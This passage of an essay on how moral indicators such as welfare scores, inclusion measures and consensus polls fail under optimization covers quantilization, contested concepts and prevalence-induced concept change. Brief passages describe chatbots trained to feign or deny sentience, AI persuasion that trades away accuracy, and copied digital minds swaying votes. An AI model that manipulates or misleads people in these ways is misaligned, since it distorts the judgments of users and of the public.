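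Demski and Garrabrant describe a more definite way to limit optimization, called quantilization. The ministry starts with a set of options that it trusts on average, keeps the best-scoring fraction f and picks one of those at random. If the scores in the trusted set are wrong by c on average, the chosen option will be overestimated by no more than c/f on average. In the illustration with 1,000 states, an agent that picks at random from the top 100 has a 1 percent chance of disaster and an average value to people of 0.89. Picking from the top 10 raises the chance of disaster to 10 percent and lowers the average value to 0.81, and taking the top state makes disaster certain.

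Cross and colleagues also recommend designs of this kind, but it is hard to know which options to trust and where to set f. When the agent in the illustration narrows its choice from the top 100 to the top 10, the average score rises from 0.901 to 0.910, so a ministry that looked only at scores would think the change was an improvement. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find in advance the point at which optimization turns harmful, because that requires knowing how the error behaves, which in turn requires a mathematical description of the goal. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimization on principle. Their argument is persuasive when nobody can observe the goal at all. But Gao and colleagues could predict the turning point once they had gold scores to fit, and a ministry that can afford an occasional thorough study of how people's lives are going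 has something similar to those scores.

### Machines that show the signs of feeling

An inclusion indicator can fail in unfamiliar situations even when nobody optimizes for it. To decide which animals deserve moral consideration, scientists look for behavioural markers of sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain. These markers include tending wounds and accepting limited harm to get food. They are reasonable evidence of sentience in a crab, because a crab has never learned from others what pain is supposed to look like.

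Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing pain, fear and pleasure. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that a system trained on human text can reproduce the behaviour we treat as a sign of sentience whether or not it feels anything. He calls this the gaming problem, and it can arise without anyone intending to deceive.

Suppose that a marker appears in 90 percent of sentient species and 10 percent of the others. If we thought an animal was 5 percent likely to be sentient, finding the marker would raise our estimate to 32 percent. But if a system trained on human text would show the marker 99 percent of the time whether or not it was sentient, finding the marker would leave an initial estimate of 5 percent unchanged. The marker is uninformative for this system, but that isn't evidence that the system lacks feelings.

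The gaming problem is mainly a causal failure, despite its name, because training on human text is an intervention that produces the marker in a way that need not involve sentience. It becomes adversarial if a company makes its chatbot seem sentient to keep customers attached to it, or trains it to deny having feelings to avoid regulation. Birch suggests looking for signs deeper in how a system computes, which imitation of human text would be less likely to produce. That requires a theory of which computations matter, and scientists disagree about this even for animals.

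### Minds that can be copied

A welfare total and an election both count individuals, and both rely on new individuals being slow and expensive to produce. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider what would happen if some minds were software. Their owners could copy these minds in minutes, and some might turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human.

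Suppose that a country has 50 million adults with an average life satisfaction of 7, and that a firm starts running 100 million copies of a digital mind that rates its own life satisfaction at 9. The country's total rises from 350 million points to 1,250 million, and its average from 7 to 8.3, though no existing person's life has improved. If the copies feel nothing, this is the causal failure that Birch describes, on a larger scale. If they are as happy as they report, the total is accurate, but a rising score no longer indicates that the society treats its members well. That relation held only while populations changed slowly, so this is an extremal failure, although someone who thinks that only the sum of happiness matters would not consider it a failure.

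The failure becomes adversarial when votes are at stake. If ten million voters reject a proposal by six million to four million, its supporters need just over two million copies of a sympathetic mind to reverse the result. The copies would also agree with each other because they began as the same mind, so their unanimity is worth about as much as one opinion. The unanimous judges were unreliable for the same reason, because they shared a bias.

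A law could give each group of copies a single vote. But copies that had lived apart for twenty years might have a fair claim to be individuals, so a strict rule risks excluding beings who deserve a vote. If the law made exceptions for copies that differ, owners could alter each copy slightly and claim that it was a new individual, which would let whoever can afford the most computing power win elections.

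### Agreement from a persuasive machine

AI systems can already change the opinions that consensus indicators measure. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which conversations with AI systems shifted people's views on political issues. A ministry might be able to use such conversations to increase support for a reform.

Persuasion, like other social influence, isn't a failure in itself, because people may have heard a better argument. It is a causal failure if the system would have moved people just as far towards the opposite view. We have some reason to worry about this, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The failure is adversarial if a lobby group uses such a system because it knows the ministry adopts whatever most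 people support.

A ministry can check for the causal Goodhart effect before it relies on the new consensus. It could randomly assign people to talk with either a system that argues for the reform or an equally good one that argues against it, and ask for their views again a month later. If both groups have moved equally far towards the side they heard, then having everyone talk to the first system would produce a consensus for the reform, but that consensus would be no evidence that the reform was right. If the case for the reform persuades far more people than the case against it, that is better evidence, provided both systems kept to the facts.

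## When people disagree about what the indicator should track

Suppose the ministry interviews everyone in the country, without error, before and after a reform, and finds that reported life satisfaction has risen by half a point while people's daily moods have got slightly worse. The ministry could not find out whether welfare has risen by running a better survey, because the answer depends on what welfare is. The four kinds of failure all assume a single goal G that the indicator is meant to track. If people hold different conceptions of welfare, inclusion or progress, there are several candidates for G, and the same indicator can track one but not another.

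### Disputes that outlast the facts

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, called a concept essentially contested if using it properly inevitably involves endless disputes about its proper use. He used a picture to show how these disputes differ from ordinary ones. People who disagree about whether the artist used oils can examine the paint, because they agree on what "painted in oils" means. But knowing everything about the paint may not settle whether the picture is a work of art, because people dispute the proper use of that term.

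Gallie's main illustration is an imaginary championship in a bowling game with no points or judges. The champions are whichever team plays best, but each team has its own style, and every team's supporters call their own team the champions. The contest is over what counts as good play as well as who plays well. Gallie gives seven conditions for a concept to be contested in this way, and thinks democracy meets them fairly closely.

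| Condition | The bowling game | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| The concept credits a valued achievement | Playing the game best | Calling a decision democratic usually praises it |
| The achievement has several parts | Every throw has speed, direction and spin | Elections, equal access to office, participation |
| People can rank the parts differently | One team prizes speed, another direction | Different parties put different parts first |
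| New circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict | A new ground may suit an unexpected style | Targets rise and fall with what is politically possible |
| Each side knows that others contest its use | Supporters defend their team against the rest | Governments that deny free elections also claim the word |
| All sides acknowledge a common model | An earlier team whose play everyone admires | A long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality |
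| The competition plausibly helps to develop the original achievement | Rivalry improves everyone's bowling | Gallie leaves this open |

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. The last two separate it from a merely confused one, where people use the same word for different things and could stop arguing once they noticed. Gallie also thought that a points system for this championship would be difficult, if not impossible, to operate, because nobody could say whether one team had done more with speed than another had done with direction. A moral indicator has the same problem because it is this kind of points system.

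Inclusion fits the conditions about as well as democracy does. Welfare fits less neatly, since a pleasant life isn't clearly an achievement and there is no single life that everyone takes as a model. But a dispute over an indicator's goal can cause problems even if it isn't endless, as long as competent people who have all the facts still disagree, partly because of their values.

These disputes can still be rational. Gallie imagines a supporter who wavers between two teams. One brilliant performance can give her a good reason to switch, and supporters who don't switch can recognize that it is a good reason. He therefore rejects the idea that an argument is genuine only if it could eventually convince everyone.

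### Empirical claims with a value judgment inside

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" a mixed claim. A mixed claim asserts a causal or statistical relation, and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. (A prudential judgment is about what is good for a person.) The ministry's claim that one policy produces welfare more cheaply than another is also mixed.

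Psychologists mostly understand well-being as a balance of good over bad feelings, as satisfaction with one's life as a whole, or as flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. Each choice rules out some findings in advance. Alexandrova points out that researchers who use a life-satisfaction questionnaire can't find that a constant complainer is doing well, and those who measure feelings can't find that a tortured artist is, however firmly she endorses her life.

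One way to remove the value judgment is to make the claim conditional, as in "If well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes are associated with less of it." Alexandrova considers this as a way to carry out a proposal by the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who wanted scientists to estimate how far something meets a standard without endorsing the standard. She replies that someone must still choose which conditional claims to investigate. Researchers can't study every conception of well-being, since philosophers and religious traditions have proposed so many, including the knowledge of God. Nor can they just adopt the public's conception, because people disagree about what well-being is.

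She doesn't think researchers should leave the choice to philosophers either. Value questions come up throughout a study, for instance when a psychologist decides which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. Researchers also learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being partly because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions.

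The conditional form is still useful to a ministry, because it stops officials from announcing that welfare has risen when they know only that life satisfaction has. But the ministry has to spend its budget, and when it ranks policies by life satisfaction, it acts as if the condition were true. Alexandrova warns of imposition, where researchers apply a conception of welfare that the people they study have good reason to reject, and of inattention, where researchers don't notice that they have made a value judgment. She reports a British Treasury economist's remark that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

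### One score and several goals

We can build this disagreement into the model by replacing G with a set of goals, one for each conception. In this toy case, M is a region's average life satisfaction, free of sampling error. Evaluative welfare is how well people's lives go by their own considered judgment, emotional welfare is how they feel from day to day, and capabilities are what they are able to do and be, such as to stay healthy or take part in politics. If everything follows a normal distribution and we count in standard deviations from the average, the expected value of each goal is its correlation with M multiplied by the score:

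E[Gᵢ | M = m] = ρᵢ × m

| Conception | Correlation with the score (ρ) | Expected goal at a score of 1 | Expected goal at a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative welfare | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Emotional welfare | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Capabilities | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Largest difference | | 0.6 | 1.8 |

A region that scores 3 is good by every conception, but not equally good. By evaluative welfare it can expect a level that only about one region in 300 exceeds, and by capabilities a level that nearly one in five exceeds. (The figures compare how unusual the region is by each standard. They don't show that a standard deviation of capabilities is worth as much as one of emotional welfare.)

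As long as the ministry ranks regions by this one score, the disagreement doesn't change the order, since a higher score predicts a better outcome under all three conceptions. The disagreement matters when the ministry chooses between indicators. Suppose a second index correlates at 0.9 with capabilities and at 0.3 with evaluative welfare. If the ministry compares a region that scores 1 on the first index with a region that scores 1 on the second, each camp prefers its own region by 0.6. If the ministry selects more strongly and finds regions that score 3, each camp prefers its own by 1.8, so it becomes three times as important to know who is right.

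Philosophers also disagree about what counts as moral progress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kitcher thinks that moral rules developed to solve "altruism failures", in which members of a group ignore one another's interests, and that progress means solving them better. Hayek judged progress by how well human desires are satisfied. A long boom that made people richer and more callous would probably be progress by Hayek's standard and decline by Kitcher's.

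### Where moral theories separate

Scott Alexander argues in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that such disagreements can stay hidden until people consider extreme cases. He starts with rankings of countries by happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is.

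His explanation is that people learn the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These cases fit several definitions, so two people can learn different ones without noticing. Both will say Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, but in his illustration one rates Finland 5 and Costa Rica 4, while the other rates Costa Rica 5 and Finland 4.5.

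Some of his readers suggested principal component analysis, a statistical technique that combines several measures into a single score capturing as much of their variation as possible. As one of them replied, the technique can't determine whether emotion or satisfaction matters more to happiness. The same is true of any composite welfare index that takes its weights from the data.

Alexander then extends the argument to morality. Under utilitarian, religious and rights-based theories alike, people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to the extreme, utilitarianism might mean filling the universe with drugged, blissful rats, and a religious theory might mean having everyone sing praises in giant jewelled cubes. We find these theories plausible largely because they fit ordinary cases, which gives us little reason to prefer one of them in extreme cases.

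He doubts that "tails coming apart" is quite the right description. A person with an exceptionally strong grip still has fairly strong arms, but a religious believer would find a universe of blissful rats abominable, not second best. The table of three conceptions has the same limitation, because every goal in it rises with the score. A curved relation can show the more serious kind of disagreement. Suppose one person's values follow G = M and another's follow the curve from the earlier toy example, G = M − M³/100. Their valuations hardly differ at scores up to 2, so they could work together for years without suspecting that they disagree. At a score of 12, the first person values the outcome at 12 and the second at about −5.

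The separation can also happen within one theory. Alexander's example is utilitarianism, which works well enough while creating people is hard. If it became easy, some utilitarians would want to create as many happy people as possible and others would want to create none.

He exaggerates how much people agree about ordinary cases. People disagree deeply about familiar issues such as abortion and meat-eating. Gallie gives an even more everyday example, in which one person calls a man a good husband and another concedes that he was faithful, sober and hard-working but still has reservations. The safer claim is that unfamiliar cases add new disagreements to existing ones.

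### The four failures with more than one goal

Regressional failure depends on the error in an indicator, and people who disagree about the goal also disagree about what counts as error. A region might score high on welfare because its people are proud of their achievements, even though they are often anxious. The score is then partly error to someone who identifies welfare with feelings, but entirely accurate to someone who identifies it with people's judgments of their lives. Collecting more answers to the same question reduces sampling noise for both of them but doesn't remove this difference.

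Better data can make the disagreement larger. If half of the variation in scores came from sampling noise (a reliability of 0.5), each correlation in the table would shrink to about 0.71 times its current value, and the largest difference at a score of 3 would be about 1.3 instead of 1.8. Everyone expects less of a high score that may be luck, so people have more reason to care what the score measures once the ministry has ruled out luck. Other kinds of evidence, such as what became of the orphans, can still change someone's conception.

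Extremal failure is harder to define. When the conceptions imply opposite answers about an extreme society, its score is misleading under one conception and correct under another. In other cases, there may be no answer yet under any conception. If people could take a pill that made them want only what they already had, someone who thinks that welfare consists in getting what one wants would have to decide whether to count a person's old desires or her new ones. Until now, nobody has needed to decide. Gallie's condition that a contested concept is open implies that such situations will arise, because proper use of the concept in one situation is no sure guide to its use in the next. Until there is an answer, the indicator can't fail to track it, but a ministry that keeps raising the score is in effect choosing one.

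The causal diagram can depend on a person's conception of what the indicator should track. Gallie lists three things that people may put first in democracy: the majority's power to choose and remove governments, equal access to positions of leadership, and continuous participation by citizens at every level. Someone who puts majority power first might regard women's share of seats as only an effect of inclusion, since women win more seats where their votes carry weight. Someone who puts participation first might regard the share as a cause of inclusion, because other women see a woman lead and join in. Someone who puts access to leadership first might regard it as part of inclusion.

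| How seats relate to inclusion | Causal diagram | What a quota does for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| They express it | Inclusion → seats | Nothing |
| They cause it | Seats → inclusion | Whatever an experiment finds |
| They partly constitute it | No arrow, because seats are part of inclusion | Raises it at once, by however much seats count |

A randomized trial can measure how a quota affects girls' schooling or men's attitudes, but it can't settle whether the seats themselves belong in G.

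Disagreement also complicates accusations of gaming. Suppose the ministry pays schools for their pupils' life satisfaction, and scores rise at one school after it replaces competitive sports with daily meditation. An inspector who thinks welfare means developing one's abilities accuses the school of lowering its pupils' expectations to earn the bonus. The head teacher believes that calm is what makes a life go well. She resembles Gallie's supporters, who try to win others over because they believe their team really is playing the game best.

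It helps to ask whether she would defend the change in public, and whether she would keep it if the bonus ended. The managers who reportedly held sham interviews at Wells Fargo would fail both tests, since no serious conception of inclusion counts a sham interview. But people easily come to believe in whatever conception earns them money, so sincerity doesn't rule out adversarial pressure.

Treating disagreement as cheating is a serious mistake, because a fine that may deter a cheat doesn't answer the objections of someone who disagrees. Gallie hoped that people who recognized a concept as contested would argue better, since they would see lasting critical value in their opponents' views. He admitted that some might instead conclude that persuasion was hopeless and turn to force.

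To separate the two sources of trouble, imagine that everyone woke up tomorrow with the same conception of welfare and inclusion:

| Failure | What would remain | What would disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Sampling noise and the luck of the top scorer | Disputes over which part of an accurate answer is error |
| Extremal | Unmeasured goods, and scores outside the range anyone has checked | Opposite verdicts on the same extreme society |
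| Causal | Question-order effects and other routes that bypass the goal | The dispute over whether seats are part of inclusion |
| Adversarial | Lying, sham interviews and neglect of unmeasured work | Accusations of gaming that rest on a different conception |

Most of the damage described so far is in the middle column and would arise for any imperfect measure, even one of something as uncontroversial as the size of a harvest. A shared conception might also still be unsettled, in which case everyone would have to decide together about the pill.

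### How much agreement does a warning need?

Some claims about welfare hold whichever conception is right. Alexandrova recommends that researchers check for this before they try to settle a dispute. At their best, she says, measures of child well-being capture conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to others, which would be good by every major theory. Her example of a claim that fails the check is that economic growth promotes well-being. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. (Kahneman later co-wrote a study which found that, for most people, happiness does keep rising with income, so the two measures may diverge less than the example suggests.)

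The warning that maximizing an incomplete indicator ends badly passes this check surprisingly well. Neth asks which changes to the numbers that represent value would preserve each of his conditions. Compactness survives only a change of scale, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it depends on how large the differences in value between states are. Actual Balance survives any change that keeps states in the same order. Minimal Balance survives any change that keeps the same states at the top, even if it reorders the others.

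| Warning about maximizing the indicator | What value must supply |
|---|---|
| It misses the best attainable state (Minimal Balance) | Which attainable states are best |
| It eventually leaves society worse off than today (Actual Balance) | An order of states from better to worse, which may have gaps |
| It loses more than it would cost to measure and maximize the true value (ideal proxy loss) | The sizes of the differences between states |

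These results concern how much structure value has, not how far people agree. If two people rank all states alike and disagree only about the distances between them, Actual Balance holds for both or for neither. People with different conceptions will rank some states differently. But because Neth allows gaps in the order, the ministry can keep only the comparisons that every conception supports and leave the other pairs unranked. If all sides agree that society today is better than any attainable society with beauty at its minimum, and today's society has more beauty than that, they must agree that maximizing happiness alone would eventually make things worse.

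People who disagree about what the indicator should track can all reject the result of maximizing it, each because of a different loss. In the model, maximization drives every unmeasured good to its minimum, so one person can object to the loss of beauty and another to the loss of friendship. This only requires that each person's conception of what should be tracked include at least one unmeasured good.

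In the example of happiness and beauty, people can disagree widely about how to weigh the two and still accept the warning. Maximizing happiness took the country from 3 units of each to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Anyone who gives happiness less than 2.4 times the weight of beauty will judge this result worse than the starting point, and anyone who gives it less than 19 times the weight will agree that a better one was attainable. But a strict hedonist, who gives beauty no weight of its own, will see no failure.

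People can agree about where maximization ends up and still disagree about where to stop. Suppose the ministry first raises happiness without affecting beauty, then starts to trade beauty for happiness. Someone who weights them equally will want to stop at about 3.58 units of happiness, before any trade. Someone who gives happiness four times the weight will want to continue to 4, even though this loses one unit of beauty. Under Neth's chill optimization, the ministry should stop when things start to get worse, but these two people would disagree about when that happens.

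### Asking the public

When a claim does depend on which conception is used, Alexandrova wants the people it affects to help choose the conception. Her example is the UK Office for National Statistics' consultation "What matters to you?", which ran between 2010 and 2012. The office published possible measures and asked whether they were complete and struck a good balance between subjective and objective items. The final measure included happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning alongside items such as life expectancy and educational achievement.

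She would like to go further and hold deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of the public meets in small groups, hears from experts and discusses the options. Researchers and policymakers would take part too. She concedes that these polls are expensive and may not work, but she wants to try them because she thinks a science can deserve trust without having found the true theory of well-being. She writes in The Brains Blog's *Can the science of well-being be value free?* that the legitimacy of the science depends on making value judgments openly, including the relevant parties and paying attention to conflicts of values.

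A consultation leaves two problems. The statistical office dealt with disagreement partly by including as many items as was practical, but someone still has to decide what to do when one item rises and another falls. The ministry would also be choosing its welfare indicator by agreement, which is itself an indicator that can fail. A lobby that expects to do well under a particular index could fill the meetings with its supporters. Choosing participants at random makes it harder to fill the meetings this way, for the same reason that it protects Community Notes.

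### Temperature had no independent standard either

A scientist might reply that welfare is not special. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how physicists developed reliable thermometers before they had a reliable way to check them. Mercury and alcohol thermometers could agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between, and nobody could look up the true temperature. Scientists compared instruments, preferred those that gave consistent results, and used what they learned to improve their instruments and theories. Alexandrova also accepts Nagel's point that physicists and biologists face questions about standards when they use concepts such as efficiency and anaemia.

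The reply works against the claim that welfare is unmeasurable because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers can compare surveys, diaries and behaviour much as physicists compared thermometers. But physicists largely agreed on how to judge between rival theories of heat. Gallie draws this contrast himself, arguing that competition between scientific hypotheses works because scientists accept general methods for deciding between them, whereas rival uses of a contested concept are never decisively defeated. Even if all our welfare measures converged, someone could still reasonably ask whether they were measuring welfare.

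GDP is a closer parallel. Statisticians agreed on a definition that leaves out most unpaid housework, and they can now be right or wrong about a country's GDP. But their agreement didn't settle whether a country with a higher GDP is doing better, and people who disagree about that now argue about what GDP leaves out. A ministry could likewise define a WELLBY precisely and still have to decide whether it should want more of them.

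### If one conception is correct

Moral realists hold that moral claims can be true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist about welfare can say that there was only ever one G and that people with other conceptions of welfare are mistaken. On this view, a long dispute doesn't remove the fact, just as a long dispute about the age of the Earth didn't change its age. Alexander says that his puzzle troubles only subjectivists like himself, and that an ethical naturalist, who holds a related view, should "just do the thing that's actually ethical".

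This restores the original model, but the ministry still has to find out which goal is the right one. Suppose that it gives evaluative welfare a 50 percent chance of being the correct conception, emotional welfare 30 percent and capabilities 20 percent. The expected gain at a score of 3 is then

0.5 × 2.7 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.98

If realism is right, the true figure is 2.7, 1.5 or 0.9, but more answers to the life-satisfaction question won't show which. Adding the goods together also treats one standard deviation of each as equally valuable, which is another value judgment. Realism therefore turns the disagreement into uncertainty about which figure is true, and the ministry still faces most of its practical difficulty.

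Whether we are realists about welfare does change what we should say about unfamiliar cases. A realist will usually say there is a right answer about the pill that changes people's desires, even if nobody has thought of it, so the indicator can miss it. Someone who thinks that our use of the word "welfare" fixes what welfare is may say there is no answer yet. If someone proposes handing out the pill to maximize life satisfaction, the realist has a reason to wait for better arguments, while the other may think that waiting is useful only if it helps people make up their minds.

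We could know the correct theory of well-being and still not know how to measure it. Alexandrova thinks that theories such as hedonism can inspire measures of well-being but can't justify them, according to a review of her book *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A hedonist who knew that pleasure was the only good would still have to find out whether a mood diary measured it.

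### If agreement helps to make a view right

Constructivists about morality think the right answer depends on what people would agree on. Alexandrova mentions John Rawls and Gerald Gaus among the philosophers who justify political principles by more or less ideal deliberation. Kitcher's ideal conversation, in which people have full information and mutual sympathy, is similar. On these views, agreement under suitable conditions is part of what makes a moral view right, which changes what a consensus indicator can miss.

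| View | What a unanimous poll can get wrong |
|---|---|
| Realism | The moral facts, even if everyone was informed and free to speak |
| Constructivism | What people would agree on under suitable conditions |
| Actual agreement is all that matters | Only the count |

Hardly anyone would defend the last view for moral questions, since it implies that slavery was right wherever nearly everybody accepted it. The constructivist still distinguishes M from G, so all four failures remain possible. A small sample can exaggerate support, fear can produce unanimity, a persuasive machine can change opinions without improving anyone's reasons, and a lobby can organize votes. The constructivist can't say that people reached agreement under fully suitable conditions and were all wrong, but a realist can, and may regard this as the most dangerous failure because the indicator would show nothing unusual.

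The constructivist has to say which conditions are suitable, and people disagree about that too. Someone who requires only full information may accept a consensus that someone who also requires equal power would reject. Fair deliberation looks at least as contested a concept as welfare, so the dispute over G becomes a dispute over when agreement counts. Alexandrova notes that researchers who study well-being have no access to ideal deliberation anyway. She thinks this favours the pragmatist approach of looking for values that survive public criticism and that people have tried out in practice.

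Realists and constructivists can nevertheless support the same test of a consensus. The ministry could take a random sample of people who agree on a reform, give them more information and time, let them hear from those the reform would harm, and ask them again in private. If many change their minds, a realist will treat this as evidence that the first consensus was mistaken, while a constructivist will conclude that it wasn't the kind of agreement that could make the reform right. If nobody changes their mind, the constructivist has more reason than the realist to stop investigating whether the reform is right.

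## When the standard changes as the indicator improves

People who share a conception of abuse or welfare today may apply it differently in thirty years. Care-home inspectors may come to report acts they once overlooked, and someone may rate a life 6 that she would once have rated 7. Such changes often happen because conditions are getting better, and the indicator can then fail to show the improvement.

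### A flat count

Suppose care-home residents suffer 100 abuses in one year, and staff recognize and record half of them. Ten years later, residents suffer 50 abuses, and staff record every one.

recorded abuses = actual abuses × share recorded

The count is 100 × 50% = 50 in the first year and 50 × 100% = 50 in the second. Abuse has halved, but a minister who read only the published counts would conclude that ten years of reform had no effect.

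The share can rise because the definition of abuse widens to include, for example, shouting at a resident. It can also rise under the same definition if inspectors visit more often or believe residents more readily. In a survey, respondents can change what they mean by a 7. These changes can happen without anyone trying to raise the score, but a campaign against abuse usually teaches people to notice it. The campaign then advances the goal without improving the indicator, which is the reverse of causal failure.

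### Blue dots and unethical experiments

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports such a shift in the laboratory. Harvard students judged a long series of items one at a time, and for some students, one kind of item became rare partway through.

| Question | Items judged | What became rare | Later change in judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 1,000 | Blue dots, from 50% to 6% | More purplish dots counted as blue |
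| Is this person a threat? | 800 | Threatening faces, from 50% to 6% | More neutral faces counted as threats |
| Should researchers be allowed to run this study? | 240 | Unethical proposals, from 33% to 4% | Students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals |

Students who saw the same mix of items throughout kept roughly the same standard. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. Such a study is no more harmful when the other proposals are mild, so a reviewer who becomes stricter for that reason alone is making a mistake.

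The shift was hard to prevent. It occurred even when the students knew that blue dots would become rarer, and also when the change was sudden. In another version, the researchers told some students to judge the same dot the same way throughout. They gave others the same instruction and offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent. The instruction alone didn't reduce the shift, which had a statistical estimate of 27.8, compared with 22.0 for students given no instruction. Adding the bonus reduced it somewhat, to 15.3. When blue dots became more common, the students' concept of blue narrowed.

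Levari and colleagues suggest that institutions working to reduce a social problem may for this reason fail to recognize their own success. They take no position on whether today's wider concepts of aggression or prejudice are good or bad. That caution is sensible, since the students judged alone in a single session, whereas societies argue about their concepts and change them over decades.

### Later tests and rival explanations

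*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) repeated the dot and ethics tasks with 60 younger and 60 older adults. The older group changed its standards less in both tasks, partly because they tended to repeat their previous answers. Confidence may matter too. In *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Ammalainen and Eppinger had 81 people sort cartoon-like characters. Those who were more confident before the change made fewer false identifications after it.

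Feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) cut the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent. People who received no feedback showed the usual effect and called more dots blue. Those told after each answer whether they were correct called fewer dots blue. This decrease matches older research in which people searching X-rays of luggage missed more weapons when weapons were rare. In a second experiment, which used shapes, people who had done a round with feedback didn't widen the category in a later round without it.

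A care home inspector rarely learns whether a borderline judgment was right, so her position is closer to that of the people without feedback. Her employer could give her practice cases with agreed answers, but the feedback would hold her to the standard of whoever chose those answers, whether or not it was a good one.

The evidence is less settled for judgments that are more social. In a 2022 study, young women became more likely to judge other bodies overweight as they saw thin bodies more often. The organization Clearer Thinking repeated the study with 201 participants and didn't find the effect. It attributes this largely to a flaw carried over from the original design, which showed very few of the bodies that people found ambiguous. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence against the effect.

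One explanation, range-frequency theory, is that people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among all the items. If proposals have harm scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, a proposal at 40 is 40 percent of the way up the range and more harmful than 40 percent of the others. If only 6 percent of proposals now come from the upper half, and scores are still spread evenly within each half, the range is the same but the proposal at 40 is more harmful than about 75 percent of the others. The average of its position and rank rises from 0.40 to about 0.58, so a reviewer who rejects proposals with an average above 0.5 will now reject it.

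In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 study by Levari that supports this account. The effect shrank or disappeared when he added more extreme examples of the rare category, which kept the ambiguous items in the same relative position. A conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reports that the mix of colours also changed how similar people found them when they weren't asked to categorise them. So people may come to see the items differently, not just label them differently.

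The psychologist Robert Wilson proposed a model in which each judgment depends on the current item, recent items and recent answers. People contrast an item with those just before it, which widens the rare category, but they also tend to repeat their answers, which counteracts the widening. These influences operate even when the mix of items doesn't change. Albrecht and Spektor found that a small neural network trained to classify a sequence of inputs did the opposite of Levari's students and favoured the category that had become common. Systems that learn by reducing their errors generally do this, so an automated coder that replaced human ones might instead start to overlook rare abuses.

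### Are human rights improving?

Every year Amnesty International and the US State Department publish reports on human rights abuses around the world, and political scientists turn these reports into scores. The scores had shown no improvement over about 35 years. In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argued that practices had improved, but that monitors had raised their "standard of accountability" by looking harder for abuse, looking in more places and classifying more acts as abuse.

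To separate the two changes, he used a latent-variable model, which combines several imperfect indicators to estimate something nobody can observe, in this case a government's respect for rights. He let the standard change over time for scores based on the yearly reports, but held it fixed for records of events such as mass killings, which researchers revise when new evidence appears.

In a toy model, r is the average respect for rights and s is the strictness of the reports. The log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that a report classes a country as a torturer are s − r, and the log-odds that the event records show a mass killing there are −3 − r.

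| | Early year | Late year |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for rights (r) | 0 | 1 |
| Strictness of reports (s) | 0 | 1 |
| Countries classed as torturers | 50% | 50% |
| Countries with a recorded mass killing | 4.7% | 1.8% |

Researchers see only the last two rows. If the reports had kept the same standard, the flat torture figure would mean that respect had not changed, but then the number of countries with mass killings should not have fallen. A rise of 1 in both r and s explains both rows.

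The correction also reversed an earlier finding that countries that ratified the UN Convention against Torture had worse human rights records. With his revised scores, Fariss found that ratification was associated with greater respect for rights. This is still only a correlation, but a government relying on the old scores might have concluded that the treaty was useless.

In 2018, David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov argued that the improving trend came almost entirely from the data on rare mass killings, and that the model gave little weight to more common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. They got the same trend after replacing the data on the more common abuses with random numbers, and found no improvement when they let all the indicators influence the result in a similar way.

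The toy version has the same property. If the torture figure in the late year were 70 percent instead of 50, r would still be 1, and s would rise to about 1.8. No torture figure could count against the improvement, because the model attributes any remainder to stricter reports.

Fariss replied in 2019 that his critics had misunderstood where the standard changes. They had concentrated on how academics code the reports, but his claim was about how monitoring organizations produce them. He also defended treating mass killing as part of the same process of repression as other abuses, and presented simulations and further models that again showed improvement.

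The random-number test shows what the trend depends on, but it doesn't show that the trend is false. Any correction for a moving standard needs something that stayed fixed, and mass killings are harder to overlook or redefine than beatings in a police station. But the two may not move together. A government that stops massacring its opponents may imprison and torture them instead, and then respect for rights isn't a single quantity. It would help if historians used court files and survivors' testimony to reconstruct a sample of countries in 1980 as thoroughly as monitors now cover them. Having today's coders reread the reports of 1980 wouldn't be enough, because they can't code abuses that went unrecorded.

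### The same answer about a better life

Respondents can raise their standards too. In a simple model of a life-satisfaction answer, people place their own life between the worst and the best they can imagine:

answer = 10 × (own life − worst) / (best − worst)

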